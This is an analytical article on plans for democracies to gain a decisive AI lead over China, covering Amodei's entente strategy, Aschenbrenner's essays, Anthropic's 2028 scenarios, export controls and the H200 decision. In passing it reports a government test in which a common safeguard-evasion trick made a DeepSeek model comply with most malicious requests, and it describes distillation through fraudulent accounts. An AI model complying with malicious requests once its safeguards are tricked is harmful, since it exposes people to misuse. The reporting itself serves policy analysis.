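# Strategies for a decisive democratic lead in AI, and whether announcing them provokes a race

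## What a decisive lead in AI means, and who is said to be racing

Some AI company leaders and government officials, most of them American, argue that democracies should build a large lead over China in artificial intelligence and then use it to set terms for the rest of the world. Critics say that chasing such a lead, and saying so in public, spurs China to speed up and makes it harder for the United States and China to agree on safety.

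An exchange in September 2026 is typical. On a Saturday, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that mostly argues for slowing AI development. In it he also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and called for continued limits on selling cutting-edge chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On Sunday President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that America was leading and that "whoever wins AI, wins". By Monday, China's foreign ministry had condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as ABC News reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). State media went further, and People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*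 (2026) quoted an expert who called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless".

Chinese institutions objected to different things. The foreign ministry objected to the rhetoric, while Global Times, a state-run newspaper, objected to the measures, which it described as "containment provisions" in a Cold War playbook. The commerce ministry, answering an American accusation from a few days earlier, objected to the aim itself, saying Washington was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

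Seeking a lead, announcing that one seeks it, and taking measures to get it are separate acts, and any of them can happen without the others. A government can race in secret, boast about winning while doing little, or restrict chip sales for ordinary military reasons without seeking dominance. Western critics focus on different acts. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are chiefly worried about the seeking, which they expect to set off a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another less secure, so both arm. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is about the talk and the companies that profit from it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* largely criticizes the measures. It argues that American efforts to slow Chinese companies down have led to a contest that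 has held up an international framework for safe AI. The remedy depends on which act causes the harm. Quieter leaders would solve the problem if the cause is the talk, but would change very little if it is the chip restrictions, because Chinese planners would still know what they cannot buy.

### The technology and its inputs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. Much of the argument about a decisive lead concerns AGI and superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that machines would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that estimates have shortened quickly since.

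Building such systems requires compute, which is the computing power, mostly from advanced chips, used to train and run AI models. For more than a decade, most of the gains in AI ability have come from using more compute, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. Compute is also where the United States and China differ most. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*.

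Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to a rival. The United States introduced its main AI controls on China in October 2022 and has revised them several times. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to these chips and tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. However, the controls cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote use, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

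Distillation is another way round a shortage of chips. A developer sends a great many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. China's commerce ministry replies that many AI companies distil. Both statements can be true, since the American complaint is about whose models the laboratories copy and how they gain access to them.

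### Why a small lead might grow

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, so that progress speeds itself up. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, writing that machines able to design better machines would bring about an "intelligence explosion". Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a small test that any user could repeat, which was to ask an AI to train a language model from scratch without saying how. The AI produced a weak model, then began improving it when asked. AI companies have far more chips and better systems to try this with. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.

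The self-improvement loop can run through human researchers, AI agents, automated tests and data centres together, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, and does not require one program to rewrite its own code. In such a loop, the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next, so AI can do a great deal of research work without a loop having formed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a spreading disease. If each gain in ability makes possible a further gain half as large, the gains shrink and total only twice the first. If each makes possible a gain 1.2 times as large, the tenth follow-on gain is about six times the first, and growth sustains itself. On this account, the change comes when the process crosses a threshold of stability, however intelligent the AI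 is by then.

The faster AI improves, the bigger the advantage a given head start provides. If the ability of the best models doubles every year, a leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its follower. If it doubles every month, the same leader is 64 times as capable. These figures are only illustrative, because ability has no agreed unit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of mere months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI.

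Some people expect the calendar gap to widen as well. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI does most of the research, the pace of progress depends on how good a developer's best AI is at research, and the leader's is better. Even a shortage of chips or energy might be overcome, because the AI could help to design and produce better chips. Anthropic's version begins with compute, since more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. As models take over the research, "that loop will tighten further".

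All of this assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader's gains through distillation, espionage or published research, and that each advance is not much harder than the last. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that proponents' confidence about this is justified. They argue that very advanced AI could plausibly overwhelm a rival who has only today's systems but fail to overwhelm one who is slightly behind.

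### What makes a lead decisive

The idea of a decisive lead comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes this wording, then proposes its own test, that the holder has an effective counter to every possible move by its opponents. In policy debate, people usually use "decisive lead" more loosely to mean an advantage in AI large enough to let its holder impose terms on rivals.

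Bostrom also distinguished having such an advantage from using it. In *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) separates the question of whether one project will get far enough ahead to gain the advantage from whether it will then form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency for the whole world. Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine was more likely than a group of humans to form one.

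A commercial or scientific lead differs from a decisive one. A country can have more customers and revenue, and better models or methods, without being able to dictate anything to anyone. In the case of the United States, Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of China's, yet in September Beijing was publicly dismissing American demands. Grace describes a more extreme case, in which the world's copies of one AI outperform all human effort combined but give nobody a decisive advantage, because different parties control the copies. Similarly, a company that sold its best model to every government would have an enormous commercial lead without gaining a decisive advantage.

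The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, doubted that a small group would ever get so far ahead. New technologies normally spread, and a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than everyone else put together. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which is conceivable but unlikely. This is a good objection to the idea that one laboratory could take over, but it is weaker against a coalition of states that starts out with most of the world's AI chips. Christiano also allowed that in wartime a technology may stay within one country or alliance.

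Public statements seldom make clear which sort of lead the speaker wants. Anthropic writes of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028 that would let democracies set the rules for AI and obtain favourable terms from authoritarian states. That sounds decisive in the looser sense, but whether 12 months is enough to impose anything depends on how fast AI is improving at the time. Anthropic also rejects the word "race" because, it says, the competition has no finish line. According to an analysis in The Wire China, the Trump administration at first seemed more sceptical about AGI and cared more about keeping American chips and software in the lead worldwide. Taken literally, that is a commercial aim, though the administration describes it as winning.

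### The actors

In the United States the government controls exports, but private companies build the models. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the largest developers, and Meta is also pursuing superintelligence. The companies and the government do not always cooperate. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran.

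Washington needs allied governments to cut China off from the world's most advanced chips, because those chips depend on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Japanese suppliers. Several allies, including the European Union, India and the Gulf states, also hope to win a place in the AI industry and depend less on either great power. An American lead large enough to be decisive over China would also be decisive over most of America's allies, and Segal warns that they may never catch up if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

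The Chinese side consists of the government, under the Communist Party, and laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance, with Huawei as the main domestic designer of AI chips. Whether they are all racing for the same goal is disputed. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* that Beijing's strategy puts long-term development first. But Alibaba's chief executive has named AGI as the company's primary objective, so some Chinese firms may not share the state's priorities.

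### Public statements, 2017 to 2026

People have talked about an AI race for years. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that for most of that time they did not necessarily mean a race for world domination. That meaning became prominent in 2024.

- **July 2017:** China's State Council sets the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- **2017–2018:** the first Trump administration puts rivalry with China at the centre of its security strategy, the start of a shift that a speaker at the Carnegie Endowment follows through to Biden.
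- **October 2022:** the Biden administration calls China America's most consequential strategic competitor.
- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give a "decisive military advantage".
- **October 2024:** Amodei, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains the lead and then offers other states terms.
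- **November 2024:** a commission that advises Congress on China recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
- **January 2025:** Amodei and Pottinger (2025) write in the Wall Street Journal that the incoming Trump administration can establish a "historic advantage" for the free world.
- **January 2025:** Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, tells Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".
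- **July 2025:** the White House publishes its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*.
- **December 2025:** Chhabra tells senators that the Biden administration did too little, too slowly, to extend America's lead.
- **May 2026:** Anthropic calls for a "commanding lead" for democracies by 2028.
- **August 2026:** Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stresses the importance of actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".
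- **September 2026:** Amodei asks for a slowdown that preserves the American lead, and Beijing condemns the essay.
- **November 2026:** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for AI legislation.

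## The entente strategy: a democratic coalition gains the lead, then offers terms

The entente strategy takes up only a few paragraphs of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long and mostly hopeful essay about what AI could do for health, poverty and work. Amodei sees no strong reason why AI should favour democracy or peace. AI improves propaganda and surveillance, and autocrats rely on both. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand by the time "powerful AI" arrives, meaning a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with enough computers to run millions of copies of it.

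The coalition secures its supply chain for advanced chips, scales up its AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Amodei expects this to produce a clear advantage, though perhaps only a temporary one. The coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority, which he calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition offers to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. As the coalition grows, its worst adversaries become more isolated, until they too are better off accepting the offer. In return for giving up competition with democracies, they would get the same benefits as everybody else and not have to "fight a superior foe".

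Amodei hopes the coalition could turn its head start into a lasting advantage and bring about an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed that year, and many people in the West believed liberal democracy had won for good. He calls the plan his current guess and says it would require very wise decisions about how to balance incentives and pressure.

The coalition has to make some of this public, because potential members need to know the benefits of joining and an adversary needs to know the terms on offer. But it could make its offer without declaring that it wants military superiority, and it could restrict chip sales without saying much about why. Amodei published the whole plan at once and did not discuss how an adversary might react to reading it.

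### The name and the nuclear precedent

An entente is an understanding between states that stops short of a formal alliance. The best-known one joined Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. Amodei took the word from RAND, an American research institute that has long advised the US military. He says in a footnote that it is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that lays out roughly the same strategy. A published paper under that title is hard to find. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who opposes the strategy, credits the name to both Amodei and RAND in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), but he quotes and attacks Amodei's essay.

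Zelikow (2024), in a Hoover Institution paper, similarly urged the United States to work with allies to "secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. The paper describes the agenda as defensive and as one that should serve the whole coalition, because allied leaders will put their own countries first just as American leaders do.

Amodei likens the carrot to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States had pioneered nuclear technology, and Eisenhower used that lead to promote its peaceful uses while trying to limit its dangers. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), published three months before Amodei's essay, described what an AI version might contain. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from developing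 dangerous systems. An international body would set the standards, and each government would write them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check that each state complied. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut off its access to advanced chips and software.

O'Keefe warns that a country that receives chips or a copy of a model can leave the agreement and keep them. The benefits therefore have to be generous enough to attract members, but also of a kind that the coalition can take back. The coalition can cut off a member's paid access to a model in somebody else's data centre, but it can't take back a data centre that the member owns. However, allies that want their own AI industries may not find revocable access very attractive.

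The two plans also set different conditions for membership. O'Keefe asks for safety rules, leaves open whether only democracies can join, and notes that China has shown some openness to preventing AI catastrophes. Amodei asks for support in promoting democracy, which the Chinese Communist Party could hardly give without undermining its own rule.

The nuclear precedent applies much better to recruiting third countries than to dealing with the main rival. When Eisenhower spoke, the Soviet Union had had the bomb for four years. Under the non-proliferation treaty that eventually followed, the Soviet Union kept its nuclear weapons while most other countries agreed to do without them. Atoms for Peace is evidence that a technological leader can trade benefits for restraint with states that are far behind, but it is not an example of a superpower giving up the contest in return for benefits.

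### Aschenbrenner's version

Aschenbrenner had argued for much the same course in his June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. His main fear is a dictatorship that never ends. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or change sides. If one leader controlled robots that did their work, and AI systems assessed every citizen for disloyalty, coups and uprisings would no longer be a threat.

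Aschenbrenner fears a dictator controlling superintelligence because he wants societies to keep their ability to experiment and correct mistakes. He says he does not know what the right values are, and he does not base his fear on the superiority of Western ones. His reasoning is a good argument for keeping superintelligence out of a dictator's hands, but it is also a reason to worry about any permanent lead, including an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand.

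Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition was roughly its equal in numbers but, by his estimate, 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so that a lead of one to three years in AI could give as large an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. He thinks such a lead would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. The Gulf War does not support that last claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so he relies on guesses about what future sensors, drones and missile defences could do.

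A lead is also supposed to make AI safer. Developers may need to stop at a critical moment, say for six months, to make sure that they can control what they have built. If the rival keeps going and gains a month for every month of the pause, a country that began two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead, but one that began only two months ahead would end up four months behind and so would probably not pause. Aschenbrenner describes using a healthy lead this way as "cashing in" parts of it. But he also says that a few months could decide who dominates militarily, and a government that believes this may be unwilling to give up six months of its lead.

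He regards an early safety treaty as fanciful. He argues that arms control in the 1980s was stable because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. With AI, a country that secretly restarted its programme might be decisively ahead within months. He would therefore wait to bargain until it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would then offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits of AI, and a guarantee that nobody will interfere in their affairs, if they accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He expects them to accept because they will know they cannot win. The offer would also give them a reason not to attack Western AI projects in a last attempt to stop them.

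### The argument in five premises

Neither author numbers his premises, but both plans depend on these five:

1. Very advanced AI will be decisive, in that a state that has it can impose terms on states that do not.
2. Somebody will build it, whatever democracies decide.
3. A dictatorship in the lead would be worse than democracies in the lead.
4. Democracies can gain a large lead and hold it for long enough to use it.
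5. A large lead makes it easier to build AI safely and to bargain with rivals.

The argument concludes that democracies should seek a large lead. It does not follow that they should announce this goal, since none of the five premises is about announcements.

Premises 1 to 3 are reasons not to fall behind. A government could accept all of them and still be content with rough parity, in which each side has enough AI to deter the other. The case for a large lead needs a further reason, usually premise 5. Amodei gives another in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that even if the great powers balanced each other, each could still use its AI to repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to resist with. On this view, parity protects Americans from China but doesn't protect Chinese people from their own government.

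How strong premise 1 must be depends on how the coalition plans to use its lead. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing rarely use Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage". Amodei writes of "robust military superiority", while Aschenbrenner expects complete dominance. Superiority might be enough to deter an attack or attract allies, but making a nuclear-armed rival stop competing would take much more.

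Amodei defends premise 2 by arguing that powerful AI takes little more than the right data and a great deal of computation, so if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he argues, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement that would prevent this. His case therefore rests partly on the difficulty of verification, and it would weaken if governments found a reliable way to check what a rival's data centres are doing.

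Premises 2 and 4 are in some tension, because it is hard to see how anyone could stay far ahead if the recipe is so simple that nobody can stop it spreading. Amodei answers that chips do not spread as easily as ideas. He says China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years. Aschenbrenner had the opposite worry in 2024. He thought China could probably make enough adequate chips and build power stations faster than the United States, and that the American advantage lay in secret algorithms, which Chinese spies could easily steal. His first priority was therefore security at the AI companies, while Amodei's is export controls. Both think a lead is attainable, but each largely doubts the other's reason for thinking so.

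Premise 1 also gives a reason to doubt the bargaining half of premise 5. The more decisive the technology is, the more a rival has to fear from losing, and the stronger its reasons to stop the leader while it still can. Aschenbrenner writes that the incentives for first strikes will, at least initially, be "tremendous".

### How Amodei's plan had changed by January 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology* is much darker than its predecessor and relies less on persuasion. Amodei lists five defences against AI-powered autocracy, none of which is an offer of shared benefits. He says democracies should refuse to sell China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, which he thinks may be the most important thing they can do. He also wants them to give powerful AI to their armed forces and intelligence services, partly to weaken autocracies from the inside. If the coalition became dominant, it could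 contain autocracies and limit what they do with AI.

He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses, and would treat some uses of powerful AI for large-scale surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. He goes further and suggests, without committing himself, that people may no longer be able to accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. A coalition that adopted this view would have very little to offer the Chinese government.

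The essay also expresses more concern about the winners. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most severe threat, followed by democracies with strong AI industries and then other autocracies with large data centres, and he also lists AI companies. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop their armies and spies from turning on the public, but he writes that these might fail because AI tools need so few people to run them. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He would allow autonomous weapons only with great caution, because he fears that a handful of people could command a drone army without anybody else's cooperation.

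A decisive lead could change the country that holds it, but premise 3 compares a dictatorship with a democracy as though neither would change. The premise can still hold, since a democracy that might become tyrannical is a better bet than a state that already represses its people. But the comparison is then between probabilities, which depend on how well courts, legislatures and companies hold up at the time.

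In this essay, the lead comes mainly from slowing China down. If autocracies cannot get chips for a few years, democracies gain a buffer that they can use to build AI more carefully. Amodei admits that this care is in tension with staying ahead. He also says that a buffer against China does not by itself restrain competition between American companies, and that doing so would require a common legal framework. In January he thought that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable, but by September he was calling for a slowdown.

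### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic made the strategy more specific in May 2026 by calling for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It thought the United States and its allies might "lock in" such a lead if they acted at once, and it described two scenarios for 2028.

In the first scenario, the United States has that lead and it is growing. When an American company releases a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Chinese AI firms sell only to a narrow group of autocracies. Because the coalition is ahead, more countries want to join it. This brings it more customers and more influence over global rules, which extends the lead.

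In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind because of smuggled chips, overseas data centres, distillation and weaker export controls. China also uses AI more effectively in its economy and armed forces than the United States, so it gains ground even with slightly worse models. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and run cheap models that are good enough. Chinese hackers get further into critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere.

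Anthropic estimates that the second scenario is close to the position in May 2026. It is alarming because it is set in 2028, when Anthropic expects AI to be capable of far more damage. Considering only two scenarios also narrows the argument. Neither covers a 2028 in which the two countries are close but have agreed on limits, or one in which China responds to a growing American lead with something more drastic than smuggling and subsidies.

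Anthropic recommends that the government close gaps in export controls, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI. The gaps are smuggling, remote access to chips abroad and sales of chipmaking equipment. The action against distillation would include a law clarifying that it is illegal when done through fraudulent access, and more information sharing between AI companies and the government. The plan to deny chips is far more specific than in the 2024 essay, while the incentive for other countries has become the sale of American AI. Buying it may well benefit them, but this is a smaller promise than distributing the benefits of AI to everybody who joins the coalition.

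The paper supports premise 5 by arguing that a close contest is more dangerous. If Chinese companies were level or just behind, Anthropic argues, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. As evidence that Chinese developers take less care, it notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

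These figures show a large difference in safeguards, but not that close competition caused it. American companies were competing hard with each other and with DeepSeek at the time, and their models still refused most of the requests. The figures fit better with premise 3, since they are a reason to care who is ahead. The claim about pressure is plausible even without them. But most of the pressure on an American company may come from other American companies, and a longer lead over China would not reduce that.

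Anthropic objects to the word "race" but does not consistently avoid the idea. In the same paper, it calls the contest for AI leadership largely "a race for compute" and ends by supporting those who want democracies to be "winning in 2028". The objection still matters for the strategy. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. If the competition has no finish line, as Anthropic maintains, that moment may never come, or the two sides may disagree about whether it has.

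### What the coalition would offer, and what happens if China refuses

None of these plans contains terms that a Chinese official could accept or reject. Anthropic never says what its "favorable terms" would be. In its good scenario, the United States has leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, which are broad enough to cover almost any demand.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei hint at different terms. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of noninterference would leave the Communist Party in power. Amodei, in 2024, hoped that democracies would provide information and AI services that autocracies could not block. He imagined dissidents everywhere carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Milošević government in Serbia. A government might abandon a contest it was losing if that guaranteed its survival, but it has much less reason to do so if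 the other side hopes the deal will eventually bring it down.

It is also unclear whether China would get chips. O'Keefe would punish rule-breakers by cutting them off from advanced hardware, but the United States has already done much of this to China, which weakens the threat. The natural inducement would be to lift the export controls, but that would give up the coalition's main means of keeping its lead, and none of the plans specifies whether or when it would happen.

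Proponents say even less about what happens if China refuses the terms. Aschenbrenner writes that adversaries will have no option but to come to the table. Amodei's phrase about fighting a superior foe implies that the alternative is war, but he doesn't say who would start it. Anthropic says only that an overwhelming advantage would deter aggression. If the coalition is not prepared to attack, it can keep isolating China and maintain its lead, but China would continue to build more capable AI. On Anthropic's own favourable timetable, China would match the most powerful American models of 2028 by 2029 or 2030. The United States would have better models by then, but if the 2028 models could help somebody make a biological weapon or run a permanent police state, China's equivalents could too.

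## Winning the race as United States policy

The United States government already has a strategy, the dominance policy, whereas Amodei and Aschenbrenner could only propose one. The policy aims at American leadership in AI and treats the contest with China as a race that America has to win. Like the entente strategy, it is motivated by fear of a Chinese lead, but it came out of defence planning and industrial policy. Its content has changed much more than its language.

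### From a commission's warning to a national plan

China's 2017 AI plan alarmed American defence officials and technology companies almost at once. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. According to Transformer, the commission influenced later policy and who carried it out. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, belonged to the small group behind the Biden administration's export controls. Chhabra, who later became Anthropic's head of national security, was also in the group.

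Washington at first restricted sales to particular Chinese firms. The October 2022 rules instead covered the computing hardware behind frontier AI, a change that *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats as decisive. The administration tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024.

In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI, and warned of new threats if there were no safeguards. Amadori and colleagues quote Axios reporters, who wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China", whatever the staff said in public. By then, many officials believed that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage.

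In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It gave no specific investment strategy, Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the commission's evidence "threadbare". The Manhattan Project is also an odd comparison, because the wartime government kept it secret, while the commission proposed its successor in a published report about China.

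The Trump administration made winning the AI race official policy. In January 2025 the president ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The result, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out that July and opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in AI".

Biden's officials imposed strict chip controls and kept much of their thinking about AGI private. Trump's officials have declared the aim of winning the AI race far more publicly while relaxing some of the controls. Anyone studying whether China reacts to American statements or American actions has to consider the two periods separately.

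### Fewer rules, more data centres, more exports

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The White House described the order's safeguards as "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. The Action Plan then called for agencies to remove regulatory barriers, discouraged states from regulating AI, and urged the government, especially the Defense Department, to buy AI faster. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it did not become law.

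The administration has not rejected all oversight. Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation in September 2026 but gave no details. In a May 2026 interview, included in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had been working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they fixed security weaknesses before more capable models spread.

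The plan also speeds up approval for data centres and the infrastructure they need. The best argument for this part of the policy is that a power shortage would make the American advantage in chips worth less. Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure. China keeps 80 to 100 percent more capacity than it needs, while American regional grids typically keep about 15 percent more. However, many American towns have tried to block data centres, and candidates of both parties have avoided defending the projects.

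This policy differs from Biden's most on exports. The administration wants other countries to buy the American "AI stack", meaning chips, data centres, models and the applications that run on them. David Sacks, then the White House's senior adviser on AI, defined winning to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By that definition, a country could win without ever building AGI, and building it first would not guarantee a win.

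### The H200 decision

These two ideas of winning came into conflict in late 2025 over how much computing hardware to sell to China. Trump said he was considering letting China buy Nvidia's most advanced chips, a possibility that Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, called a "tragic mistake". In early November Trump said he would not allow it. Coons and the Republican Tom Cotton then proposed a resolution supporting restrictions on chip sales and continued American "primacy in artificial intelligence", according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025).

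On 2 December Chhabra praised the administration for keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China, but warned against selling chips that came close to them, such as the H200. He said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American firms probably had about a hundred times as many made. He believes it was foolish to let China into the World Trade Organization, and thought that relaxing the chip controls could come to look just as foolish.

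Two days later Coons and the Republican Pete Ricketts introduced the SAFE Chips Act. *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025) presents the bill as writing the administration's own limits into law. The Jerusalem Post reported that it would require the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to deny China any AI chip more advanced than those China could already buy. On 8 December Trump decided to allow H200 exports to China. Senior Democrats on the intelligence, armed services and foreign relations committees responded the same day with a joint statement, *Bennet, Shaheen, Coons, National Security Democrats Statement on President Trump's Decision* (Office of Senator Michael Bennet, 2025).

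The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, so the decision was technically consistent with what Trump had said in November. But it is hard to reconcile with the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will win permanently. A government that believed this would not sell its rival large quantities of the input the rival most lacks. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened chip controls, and that secrecy and technology controls are not yet as strict as they were in the nuclear arms race.

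The sale makes more sense if winning means market share. Sacks argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to develop its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Some of Trump's advisers also doubted that AGI was close. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea that it would arrive soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong".

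The H200 decision therefore suggests that the most influential officials were running a commercial race while describing it as a decisive one. It does not show that they were insincere about the race. Their position became harder to maintain as AI improved. In May 2026 Bessent predicted that Google and OpenAI would make "step function" gains like those of Anthropic's Mythos model. When asked about approvals for H200 sales, he said he knew nothing about them and that the Commerce Department made such decisions.

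Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes Washington's approach as maximum acceleration combined with maximum denial of chips. Since December 2025, the part about acceleration has been much more accurate than the part about chips.

### The case that officials and legislators make

Keeping the lead has support in both parties. At the December 2025 hearing, Coons asked how the United States could secure "global leadership – even global dominance – in AI" (Office of Senator Coons). A month earlier, he had said that American "prosperity and safety rests on our ability to win the AI race". Members of both parties again backed keeping the lead at a June 2026 hearing, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*.

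The parties disagree more about how to win the race than whether to try. Republicans tend to warn against overregulation, while Democrats say good safeguards can help American companies stay ahead. In *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), the Republican congressman Brian Babin argued that America's leadership was not guaranteed and depended on smart policy, not government control. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" of the contest and China the "supervillain" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026).

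Bessent said in June 2026 that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI, Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. A month earlier he had argued that a lead also helps diplomacy, because he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were in front. Trump made his September remark about winning in answer to a reporter who asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He also said that winning would help deal with the dangers, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

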